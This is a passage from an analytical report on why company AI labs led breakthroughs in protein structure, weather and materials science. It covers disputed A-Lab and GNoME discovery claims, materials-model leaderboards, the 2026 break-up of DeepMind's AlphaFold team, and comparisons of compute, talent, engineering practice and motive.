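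The A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. Software then determines whether the synthesis worked and, if not, adjusts the recipe. The developers reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, and human help raised the total to 43.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two-thirds of the products were probably known disordered compounds, which the software had mistaken for the ordered versions it was looking for. Other samples looked like mixtures of known substances. The supposed CaCo(PO₃)₄, for instance, could be a cobalt phosphate mixed with a calcium phosphate. The A-Lab's developers had identified three compounds correctly,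 but other chemists had reported them shortly before.

Such mistakes are easy to make with X-rays because they scatter off electrons, so two elements with similar numbers of electrons look much alike, and an ordered crystal can produce almost the same pattern as a disordered one. The A-Lab's software checked whether the target compound fitted the pattern. Leeman and colleagues wanted it also to check whether a known compound fitted equally well and, if so, to prefer the known one.

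In their paper, the A-Lab's developers called their targets "new" because the Materials Project marked them as theoretical, meaning that the ICSD had no record of them. Leeman and colleagues replied that this definition can't rule out the most likely mistake, because the Materials Project lists no disordered compounds and the ICSD omits many. They still praised the robots and the software's choice of recipes.

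The A-Lab's failure doesn't refute GNoME, because the A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project. But it suggests that disorder is a problem across computational materials science, and Leeman and colleagues saw the same fault in the small part of GNoME's database that they checked. A public laboratory and a company both made inflated claims of discovery, so commercial publicity can't be the only cause.

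### Who leads in 2026

Researchers now compare interatomic potentials on a public leaderboard hosted by the Materials Project. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues designed it to test how well a model can screen candidates before DFT (*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, 2025). *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, 2023) points out that a model can predict energies well and still misjudge stability, because a small error can put a crystal on the wrong side of the convex hull.

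The main discovery score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the crystals a model predicts to be stable that DFT confirms. Recall (R) is the share of all stable crystals that the model finds. GNoME's potential has a precision of 84% and a recall of about 81%, for an F1 of 0.829. The overall ranking also depends on how well models predict vibrations and the positions of atoms.

The table follows the ranking that Matbench Discovery showed in late November 2026, with the models in order of date.

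| Model | Lead builder | Kind of builder | Date | F1 | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | UC Berkeley | University | March 2023 | 0.613 | 48 |
| MACE-MP-0 | Cambridge | University | July 2023 | 0.669 | 41 |
| NequIP-GNoME | Google DeepMind | Large company | February 2024 | 0.829 | None |
| ORB v2 MPA | Orbital Materials | Start-up | October 2024 | 0.880 | 43 |
| eqV2 M | Meta | Large company | October 2024 | 0.917 | 42 |
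| MACE-MPA-0 | Cambridge | University | December 2024 | 0.852 | 25 |
| MatterSim v1 | Microsoft | Large company | December 2024 | 0.862 | 28 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | Meta | Large company | March 2025 | 0.925 | 11 |
| PET-OAM-XL | EPFL | University | January 2026 | 0.924 | 8 |
| EquFlashV2 | Samsung | Large company | June 2026 | 0.929 | 5 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | Beijing partnership | Mixed | October 2026 | 0.935 | 1 |

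When GNoME's potential joined the leaderboard in February 2024, it was far ahead of the academic models. About half the crystals that one of them, CHGNet, predicted to be stable were not. Of the models still listed, the first to pass GNoME's came eight months later from a start-up and from Meta, and Cambridge's MACE followed in December. GNoME's potential now ranks 31st of 49 on F1 and lacks the other scores needed for an overall rank.

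No single type of organization dominates the materials-model leaderboard in 2026. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced that the Swiss university had taken first place, which Meta had long held, but others have since overtaken it. Matbench Discovery's *EquFlashV2* (2026) lists only Samsung staff as authors. The DPA-4 family, now first, comes from a Beijing research institute, Peking University, the start-up DP Technology and a state institute of applied physics, according to Matbench Discovery's *DPA-4.0-Pro-MPtrj*. The leading F1 scores are so close that the exact order means little.

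Besides MatterSim, Microsoft built MatterGen, which may be its main contribution. This diffusion model proposes crystals with requested properties instead of sorting through a list of candidates.

Meta's largest contribution has been Open Materials 2024 (OMat24), a free collection of more than 110 million DFT calculations released in October 2024. All of the top 15 models, including those from universities, were trained on it. DeepMind had promised to publish GNoME's stable crystals but not the full record of intermediate calculations, and no other model on the board is listed as trained on GNoME's data.

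Different teams have trained the same design, NequIP, on different datasets, and their results show how much the data matters. A version trained only on 1.58 million structures from the Materials Project scores 0.761. An equally large version trained on 113 million structures, mostly from Meta's data, scores 0.893. Matbench Discovery's *NequIP-OAM-L* credits that version to Seán Kavanagh, then at Harvard. A larger version he later trained at Cambridge, listed in Matbench Discovery's *NequIP-OAM-XL*, scores 0.906.

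Better model designs have helped almost as much. EquiformerV3, trained on the Materials Project structures alone, scores 0.863, beating GNoME's potential, which was trained on 56 times as many structures. Training may also be starting to need less computation. DeepModeling's *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery* claims that DPA4 can match Meta's eSEN after a day of training on one consumer graphics card, where eSEN took more than 300 GPU-days.

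All these scores measure agreement with DFT, so a model can rank first on the leaderboard and still predict the ordered rare-earth compounds that Cheetham and Seshadri dismissed.

### How far GNoME supports the pattern

GNoME's catalogue of 381,000 materials is a weak example of a company outdoing the specialists, because specialists have good reasons to doubt that most entries are new. The search method is a stronger example. It raised the hit rate from about 1% to 80%, which was a large advance by the standard the field already used, and the critics thought the approach sound.

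DeepMind made that advance mainly by scaling up work begun in public science. The starting crystals, the settings for the calculations and the hull all came from public databases, and academics had already applied graph networks to the problem. Universities lacked the means to run so many calculations, so compute explains more here than it did for the first weather models.

GNoME's lead was also short. A Cambridge model passed its score about a year after the paper, using training structures from academic databases. Today's best university models do depend on data from Meta, a general AI developer. But that data comes from DFT calculations, which publicly funded supercomputers routinely run, so a government could pay for an equivalent of Meta's OMat24 dataset without training any general AI system.

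## The break-up of the AlphaFold team and other departures from company science

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. Less than two years earlier, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the model. About a week after the report, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. These events show that a narrow scientific project can lose its team when a general-purpose AI developer changes its priorities.

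### Where the researchers went

DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work over the previous year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises the newspaper's report. Some joined projects built on Gemini, Google's large language model. Others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company entirely, which implies that more than three-quarters still worked at Alphabet.

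The Financial Times based its report on its own analysis of staff moves and on people familiar with them, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). DeepMind confirmed the moves, but a spokesperson told Scientific American that many had happened more than a year earlier. If that is right, the team broke up gradually, starting well before Google fell behind its rivals in 2026.

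Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science group, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems that help scientists and might eventually automate parts of their work. The Decoder describes the old approach as abandoned, a stronger claim than Kohli made. The researchers who moved to fusion, enzymes and genomics still work on particular scientific subjects.

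### John Jumper's move from proteins to programming

Jumper spent nearly nine years at DeepMind. In the farewell post quoted by Mint, he wrote that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate. He was the first author of the AlphaFold 2 paper.

Early in 2026, Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved to a Google team called Code Strike. Google had set up the team to make its AI better at programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and Alexander Pritzel decided to join him there. Jumper hasn't said what he will work on. He may return to biology, since Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier in the year.

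Google had a commercial reason to put a protein researcher on programming tools. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's delayed models on its failure to prioritise coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed release dates in June and July 2026. Another engineer said that Google usually reorganises staff and reallocates compute when something underperforms.

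The same ability to move researchers quickly between fields had once helped DeepMind's science. Pritzel, for example, worked on both AlphaFold and GraphCast. But it also allows a company to move people out of science just as quickly. Jumper could presumably be useful on a coding team because much of what he knew about training networks applied there too.

Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the wider run of departures to aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in AI companies before they went public. Some also described burnout after long periods of 60-hour weeks. Their accounts are anonymous, and none establishes why Jumper left. Google replied that people regularly move between technology companies.

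### The change of leadership

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and doesn't have the title of chief executive. In staff memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said Hassabis would focus on the future of artificial general intelligence and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu describing his main task as delivering the company's "ambitious Gemini roadmap".

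People close to the company disagree about what the change means. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said he hadn't been pushed out. They said he had been handing over responsibility for Gemini for at least a year because he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and preferred science. The engineers who spoke to Nolan saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and DeepMind losing some of its independence. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

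These accounts are compatible. Hassabis may have wanted to leave daily management, and Google may have wanted closer control of its most important AI product. Either way, Hassabis, who chose protein structure as a project and put Jumper in charge of it, no longer runs the laboratory's daily work, and his successor's stated priority is a general model.

Scientific American reported, without naming a source, that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free had also caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. The claim deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the terms on which DeepMind released AlphaFold 3. Drug companies couldn't use the model commercially, while Isomorphic was trying to build a business on the same research.

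### The case that the job was finished

Two scientists who have known the field for decades weren't alarmed by the break-up. Moult, CASP's co-founder, called it "not surprising". He thought DeepMind had chosen protein structure as a clean test of whether the company had succeeded, and that it needed another mission once it had passed. Debora Marks, whose work on evolutionary couplings helped lead to AlphaFold, told Scientific American that she would have done "exactly the same".

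Their interpretation fits DeepMind's earlier behavior. AlQuraishi had observed that the company put large teams on problems with a clear measure of success, and by 2020 AlphaFold 2 had left little room for improvement on CASP's main measure for single protein chains. DeepMind also had less to gain from staying in a field where universities and start-ups could reproduce its models within months.

But the job was finished only by that measure. Moult himself pointed to a "whole string" of unsolved problems. DeepMind could have given these to the existing team, which had more experience with such models than almost anyone.

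The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* presents a harsher interpretation alongside the generous one. In this interpretation, the laboratory most closely associated with deep science is reorganising around the same language-model race as everyone else and losing its best-known researchers to competitors in that race. The AlphaFold researchers' later work gives some support to both interpretations. Those who went to enzyme design or Isomorphic took on problems that might naturally follow a finished project. But finishing a protein model doesn't explain why Jumper and Adler went to work on programming tools.

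### What continued

The AlphaFold prediction server and the database of more than 200 million predicted structures remained online, so biologists who use AlphaFold for routine work were not immediately affected.

Isomorphic has partnerships with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly, and Hassabis told staff that he would give Isomorphic more of his time. Work on enzymes, fusion, genomics and weather forecasting continues inside DeepMind, and Google released WeatherNext 3 a month after the change of leadership.

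Drug discovery and weather forecasting have obvious routes to revenue. Fusion is further from one, so immediate profit can't be the only reason Google continues a scientific project. But its work in these fields doesn't commit it to maintaining AlphaFold. A public database can stay online for years without anyone improving the model behind it, and biologists now depend mainly on other groups for such improvements.

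### Researchers who took their work elsewhere

Another group left Google on the day Hassabis changed jobs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. His co-founders include Oriol Vinyals (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Google had now lost both Vinyals and Pritzel, who had helped extend its methods from proteins to weather.

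Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Dean said that outside a publicly traded company, his team might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop is only partly separate from Google, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power.

### From specialised models to research assistants

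Dean's company, DeepMind's new projects and Claude Science are all part of a wider trend of AI developers increasingly treating large language models as research tools. *Η Google DeepMind «διέλυσε» την ομάδα του βραβευμένου με Νόμπελ AlphaFold* (2026), the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's account of the Financial Times report, also notes this trend.

AlphaFold only predicts structures, whereas a research assistant built on a language model can summarise published research, write a program to analyse the data and suggest the next experiment. The assistant can also run specialised models such as AlphaFold as one step in a longer task, so it doesn't necessarily make such models obsolete.

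Companies have an economic reason to favour a general assistant. Better programming ability helps a biologist analyse data and also helps sell the same model to banks and software firms, whereas a better protein model mostly helps people who study proteins. But an assistant's success is harder to judge. The Next Web calls the "AI scientist" a bigger and vaguer goal than folding a protein. Protein researchers could check a prediction against an experiment within months, but a suggested line of research may take years to prove worthwhile, and human scientists will have done much of the work.

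### What scientists use

The best large count of which AI models scientists use comes from *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 522,000 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models released by 2024. Its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include small image-recognition networks and models built for biology.

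Papers often cite a model only as background, so the team had a language model read the sentences around each citation and decide whether the researchers had run the cited model, adapted it or only mentioned it. Counting all citations as use would have overstated real use by 160% over the previous five years.

By this measure, the share of all publications that used or adapted a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy. The next table compares the models developers built with those scientists adopted. Some models belong to more than one category, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

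| Type of model | Share of models built | Share of scientific adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 51% | 25% |
| Vision | 18% | 62% |
| Biology | 16% | 4.5% |
| Multimodal | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Image generation | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Language models were the most used type only in linguistics, psychology and economics. In biology and chemistry, scientists mostly used models made for biology. Those models made up a small part of the total because so many papers in other fields used vision models to analyse images. Scientists also preferred small models. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of those built that year had at least a billion.

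Papers published up to 2024 give little sign that general assistants had replaced specialised models in the fields where AlphaFold is used. But Trišović and colleagues count only cited uses, so their count is better evidence of which tools published results relied on than of how scientists work day to day. A chemist who asks a chatbot to fix a program or tidy a paragraph will often not mention it, and surveys find that many scientists use language models. The count also stops before the more capable assistants of 2025 and 2026.

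It also can't show whether small models were the best choice. Papers that used larger models tended to appear in more prominent journals and receive more citations, even after the team adjusted for field and year. Larger models may have improved the research, but well-funded laboratories may also be more likely to use them and to publish in such journals.

In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 and linked each paper's funding to the models it cited. Publicly funded papers were more likely to involve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Papers whose authors had received cloud credits from companies were less likely to involve them. These are correlations, and scientists who already want a closed model may seek the credits that pay for it.

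Reliance on closed models grew fastest in poorer countries. Among papers from the Global South that engaged with foundation models, the share involving only models accessed through a company's online interface rose from 0.4% to 10.0%. Scientists who build a method around a closed model may be unable to repeat their analysis once the company changes or withdraws it, whereas biologists can keep using their copies of AlphaFold 2 whatever DeepMind does.

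## Comparing the cases: talent, compute, engineering and motive

The companies behind the six systems may have led because of their people, their computers, how they organised the work or what they hoped to gain. They may also have led less often than their fame suggests. The six projects differed greatly in size.

| System | Main source of data | Accelerator-days of final training | Training FLOP, in units of 10²¹ | Authors | Share from outside the company | Months until a domain institute had a comparable model |
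|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein Data Bank, public sequence databases | 700 per model | 2.2 | 34 | 3% | 7 to 18 |
| FourCastNet | ERA5 | 43 | 0.3 | 13 | 46% | 24 |
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5 | 11,500 | 37 | 6 | 0% | 15 |
| GraphCast | ERA5 | 900 | 6.4 | 18 | 0% | 14 |
| GNoME | Public materials databases, then DeepMind's own calculations | Not known | Not known | 6 | 0% | 13 |
| Aurora | ERA5, public forecasts, climate simulations | 560 | 4.5 | 18 | 17% | About 24, for ocean waves |

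The delays in the last column are not all measured the same way. For AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold came close after seven months and OpenFold matched it after 18. For the three earlier weather models, the delay runs to February 2024, when ECMWF had AIFS running at ERA5's full resolution, a year before AIFS became operational. Cambridge's MACE passed GNoME's potential on the materials leaderboard after 13 months. AIFS was already forecasting the weather when Aurora appeared, so Aurora's delay is measured on wave forecasts, which ECMWF added in May 2026.

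Every case in the table started with public data, so exclusive data can't explain why companies led. The size of the training run doesn't explain the delays either. Of the models whose training compute is known, FourCastNet used by far the least, yet it took ECMWF two years to have a model as good.

### A worked estimate of training compute

Chips differ in speed, so the table converts accelerator-days into FLOP with a simple formula:

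FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For Aurora, Microsoft used 32 A100s for two and a half weeks, which is 17.5 × 86,400 = 1,512,000 seconds. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the A100's peak speed as 310 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is

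32 × 1,512,000 × (3.1 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The utilisation is the least certain number here. Khandelwal and colleagues timed real training runs and found that estimates based on peak speed were too optimistic by a factor of six for untuned code, which implies a utilisation of about 17%. A well-tuned run might reach 50%. Aurora's true figure therefore probably lies between 2.5 × 10²¹ and 7.5 × 10²¹.

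The other rows also assume that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. For 16-bit numbers, the peak is 123 trillion operations per second for AlphaFold 2's chips, 125 trillion for Pangu-Weather's and 275 trillion for GraphCast's. If Huawei's team used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process, Pangu-Weather's figure would fall from 37 to about 5.

Narrow scientific models took very little compute to train by the standards of general AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly 4,400 times as much as Aurora's initial training, and about 400 times as much as the five known runs in the table combined. These errors of a factor of two or three, or even eight, hardly matter on that scale.

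### Compute

A training run can be tiny compared with GPT-4's and still be too large for a university. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for a single project. They typically had four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped had four for weeks. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't link several machines for one job.

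FourCastNet's final training run would take about 11 days on four A100s, allowing for the speed of the original chips. On the same basis, one AlphaFold 2 model would take ten weeks, Aurora 20 weeks, GraphCast more than six months and Pangu-Weather over three years. By this measure, only FourCastNet was within easy reach of an ordinary academic researcher.

But the survey was small, it spread by word of mouth, and most of those who replied were doctoral students, who can spend less on computing than an institution can. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, so the 32 chips behind Aurora would cost at most about $800,000. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) examined 146 leading US research universities. The median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024 in states that have traditionally won little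 federal research money, and $14.9 million elsewhere. At $800,000, Aurora's chips would take 13% of the smaller annual budget and 5% of the larger. That is a serious commitment, but a university that cared enough about the result could make it. The weather centres had less excuse, because they already ran supercomputers.

Companies have more computing power than universities, but how much more depends on the measure. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that in papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. It also found that the share of the most compute-intensive notable models built by universities fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

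*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion, using a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Academics had spent less money than company researchers on their most demanding project but reported a similar number of GPU-hours. The two findings can both be true, because an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, and universities may have older chips. Most company researchers also don't do very large runs. Respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough.

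The sharpest divide may be between rich and poor institutions, rather than between companies and universities. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of people who work on language processing, found that 87.8% of respondents had access to 9.7% of the GPUs. Respondents at large companies had more than those at universities or small companies. Ahmed and Wahed, who coined the term "compute divide", studied 171,394 computer science papers in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences if deep learning hadn't taken off in 2012. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer. So the shift to heavier computing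 favoured rich universities almost as much as companies. The universities that matched the companies' scientific models were mostly rich ones, including Washington, Columbia, Harvard, MIT and Cambridge.

The figures for all six systems cover only the final training runs, and that much computing is enough only for a team that already knows what to build. Suppose a team wants to try 50 designs, each with a tenth of the computing used for Aurora's initial training. Together the trials take 2,800 GPU-days, five times as much as that training. A team with 32 GPUs finishes them in three months. A team with four needs nearly two years, and the student in charge may graduate before the trials are done.

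Published papers rarely say how much computing went into such trials, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the total. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's computing power had mattered most in these trials. But trials can be short, as OpenFold's quick early progress and Keisler's small experiments showed.

Compute therefore explains poorly why the weather centres came second, and moderately well why DeepMind could search for AlphaFold's design so quickly. It explains GNoME best, because that project required so many physics calculations.

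### Talent

Companies have drawn AI researchers out of universities for two decades. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 of them through US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. The top 1% of company scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar shift towards the top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020.

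The people who left were often those a scientific AI project would want. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that academics were more likely to move to a company if they worked on deep learning or were often cited. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026). That researcher specialised in AI agents that use computers rather than in proteins or weather, but the same skills serve many fields, as Jumper's move from proteins to programming tools showed. A biology department that wants an expert in training networks therefore has to bid against the whole AI industry.

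Researchers rate talent above compute. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. The 90% figure is not very informative, since few scientists would say that skill hardly mattered. But when respondents had to choose what they would spend on first if their budget doubled, about half chose hiring researchers or programmers, and about a fifth chose compute.

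The history of the six systems supports the talent explanation less clearly. Jumper was fresh from his doctorate when he took charge of the AlphaFold team, so rich companies were hardly the only employers that could have attracted him. Baker's laboratory built trRosetta despite its self-described lack of deep-learning expertise, and Keisler worked alone. Each project needed only a few skilled people.

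The clearest test of how much talent mattered would be an institute hiring away a company's team. None of the cases includes such a move, because researchers mostly went to companies, as Jonathan Weyn did when he left the University of Washington for Microsoft.

Researchers also move to these companies partly because of the companies' other advantages. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that some academics leave because they need data and computers that their universities can't provide, but the team had no salary figures and so couldn't separate this from the attraction of higher pay. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi predicted that the most ambitious people interested in protein structure would now look for jobs at DeepMind rather than at drug companies such as Roche and GSK. If he was right, DeepMind gained talent by choosing to work on protein structure and doing well at it.

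Researchers who move to industry don't usually produce open scientific breakthroughs. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who moved published less and patented more. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' citations rose at first, then declined the longer they stayed. The six systems are unusual because companies put skilled people on public scientific problems and let them publish the answers.

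### Engineering practice

Company and university researchers may want different things from the same piece of work. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,000 AI papers and their code. He argues that academics tend to treat code as a means of getting published, because their careers depend on papers. For company researchers, well-maintained code brings a reputation of its own and may make money for their employer. He found that papers and code from mixed teams both did better than those from purely academic teams.

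Building a model such as AlphaFold 2 requires people who look after the code. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster takes specialized skills and that dedicated engineers often have to repair hardware failures by hand, while doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Teams can treat code as a product without sharing it, however. In the same researchers' sample of NeurIPS papers with new models, about 81% of purely academic teams had released their code, and the estimated rate for purely company teams was 32 percentage points lower.

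Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found a related difference between company and university research. Among notable language and vision models from 2022, company teams built 25 that set a new standard of performance, and academic teams built two. But academic papers drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work. On one measure of this, the median academic paper in 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Universities spread their effort over many ideas, while companies concentrated on getting the highest score, which is what a blind contest like CASP rewards. But the 25 models also reflect the companies' greater computing power, so they can't show how much the organisation of the work contributed.

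Academics also have less time for a single goal. Allen and Taufer describe researchers who must also write proposals, plan budgets and manage projects, especially at universities with few support staff. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. This drop makes a long, concentrated project harder to attempt today, but it can't explain the companies' lead because it came after all six systems.

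Team size supports this explanation less well. AlphaFold 2 and Aurora fit the idea of a large team with one goal, but Pangu-Weather and GNoME had only six authors each, no more than many university papers. Author lists may leave out people who helped, such as the engineers who kept Huawei's 192 GPUs running. Even so, a small group could evidently lead a competitive project if someone else maintained the machines.

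Later events suggest that academic organisation slows teams down but does not stop them. University groups reproduced AlphaFold 2, and ECMWF, which is not a company, caught up with GraphCast, though it had to make its own model a priority.

### Motive

DeepMind stood to gain mainly prestige, while NVIDIA could sell more chips and Huawei and Microsoft could sell more cloud services. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that companies do basic AI research partly to make their systems the standard that other people build on, which brings customers to their cloud services. They add that freedom to publish attracts scientists who care about academic recognition. A famous paper on proteins can therefore help a company hire people for quite different work.

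These motives favour different problems. A company seeking prestige needs a task that outsiders recognise as hard and a score they trust. CASP supplied both, as did ECMWF's forecasts, the standard that every weather model had to beat. DeepMind had no such contest for GNoME when it announced the project, and relied on a count of 2.2 million crystals, which impressed journalists more than it did materials chemists. A company seeking chip or cloud sales benefits more from a problem with many paying users who need computing every day. Weather is the best example among the six, which may help explain why four companies chose it.

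A company's motive should also affect what it does after a success. A company that wanted prestige can leave the field once it has won, as Google DeepMind largely did when it broke up the AlphaFold team. Companies with something to sell should stay, and NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google have all kept developing their weather models. These examples fit the motives well, but the fit may be misleading, because someone who already knows what a company did can nearly always find a motive to match. None of the companies has published the discussions in which it chose its projects.

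Organisations that had the means but made no serious attempt provide better evidence. ECMWF and the drug companies both had data and money, but neither had a strong enough reason to bet on an uncertain method. ECMWF moved quickly once Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had removed most of the uncertainty. For the drug companies, the prospect of profit wasn't enough, because any profit from better protein structures was distant and each company had a drug to finish.

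### Selective attention

The companies' lead might also be partly an illusion. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi wrote that an academic group certainly wouldn't have made the same headlines with the same improvement. Academic groups had raised the field's scores by about as much between CASP11 in 2014 and CASP12 in 2016 as AlphaFold did in 2018, and they drew few headlines, if any. He thought the earlier rise was arguably harder because it started from a lower level.

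The same thing happened with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Half went to Hassabis and Jumper, and the other half went to Baker for designing new proteins. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) names all three winners, but describes the moment as disorienting for universities because the prize had gone to research from a corporate laboratory, which is true of only half the prize.

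Fame can also distort studies that try to measure the pattern. Databases of notable AI models often include a model because many people use it, which favors companies because they can reach large numbers of users more easily. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models that qualified only on such grounds, including AlphaFold 2. They still found that companies dominate large models, so selective attention can't account for all of the difference.

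A list of successes leaves out the company projects that failed. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the spread of influenza from Google searches. It badly overestimated the 2012–13 flu season in the United States, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. IBM promoted its Watson system as an adviser on cancer treatment, but doctors complained of poor recommendations, and IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. Later that year, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew the public demonstration within three days because it produced convincing nonsense.

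All three companies had talented researchers and plenty of computing power. They lacked the kind of advantages that Baker's laboratory and ECMWF had: a well-understood problem, reliable data and a fair test. Their failures became known because the companies had launched public products. A failed internal project would leave no paper or press release, so nobody can calculate how often companies' scientific projects succeed.

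The attention a company receives may also change who competes with it. AlQuraishi wrote that DeepMind's first victory made him reconsider whether to keep working on structure prediction, and that nearly everyone he spoke to had the same worry. He advised academics to choose problems that needed fewer resources and more new ideas. If many followed such advice, DeepMind faced weaker competition in 2020 than it otherwise would have.

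Selective attention helps explain why the usual list of breakthroughs contains six company systems and omits Keisler's model and the 2017 contact predictor from Jinbo Xu's group. But it doesn't explain why those six performed so well, because press coverage can't raise a score in CASP's blind test or in ECMWF's own trial of Pangu-Weather.

### Being first and being able

Much of the disagreement over these explanations comes from confusing what made an organisation able to build a competitive model with what made it first. An organisation could build one if it had the public data, the published methods, enough chips for a training run and a few people who knew how to use them. By 2022 many universities and public agencies met those conditions for weather, and several met them for proteins once DeepMind had described its approach. To be first, an organisation also had to start before anyone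 knew that the method would work and search through designs faster than its rivals.

The reasons AI laboratories came first seem to differ by field. The public weather centres most likely waited because they lacked a motive. Protein researchers had plenty of motive, so the better explanation there is that DeepMind had a stable team that shared its results internally and could run many experiments. In materials, DeepMind's main advantage was computing power.

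These judgements rest on very few cases. The six systems are not independent examples, because they came from only four companies, with DeepMind building three of them. All four companies had skilled staff, large numbers of chips or easy access to them, professional engineers and a reason to seek attention, so comparing them with each other can't reveal which advantage mattered. That requires comparing them with organisations that lacked one of the four, and there are only a handful of those. Even these comparisons are imperfect, since Baker's laboratory had less computing power but also had DeepMind's talk to guide it.

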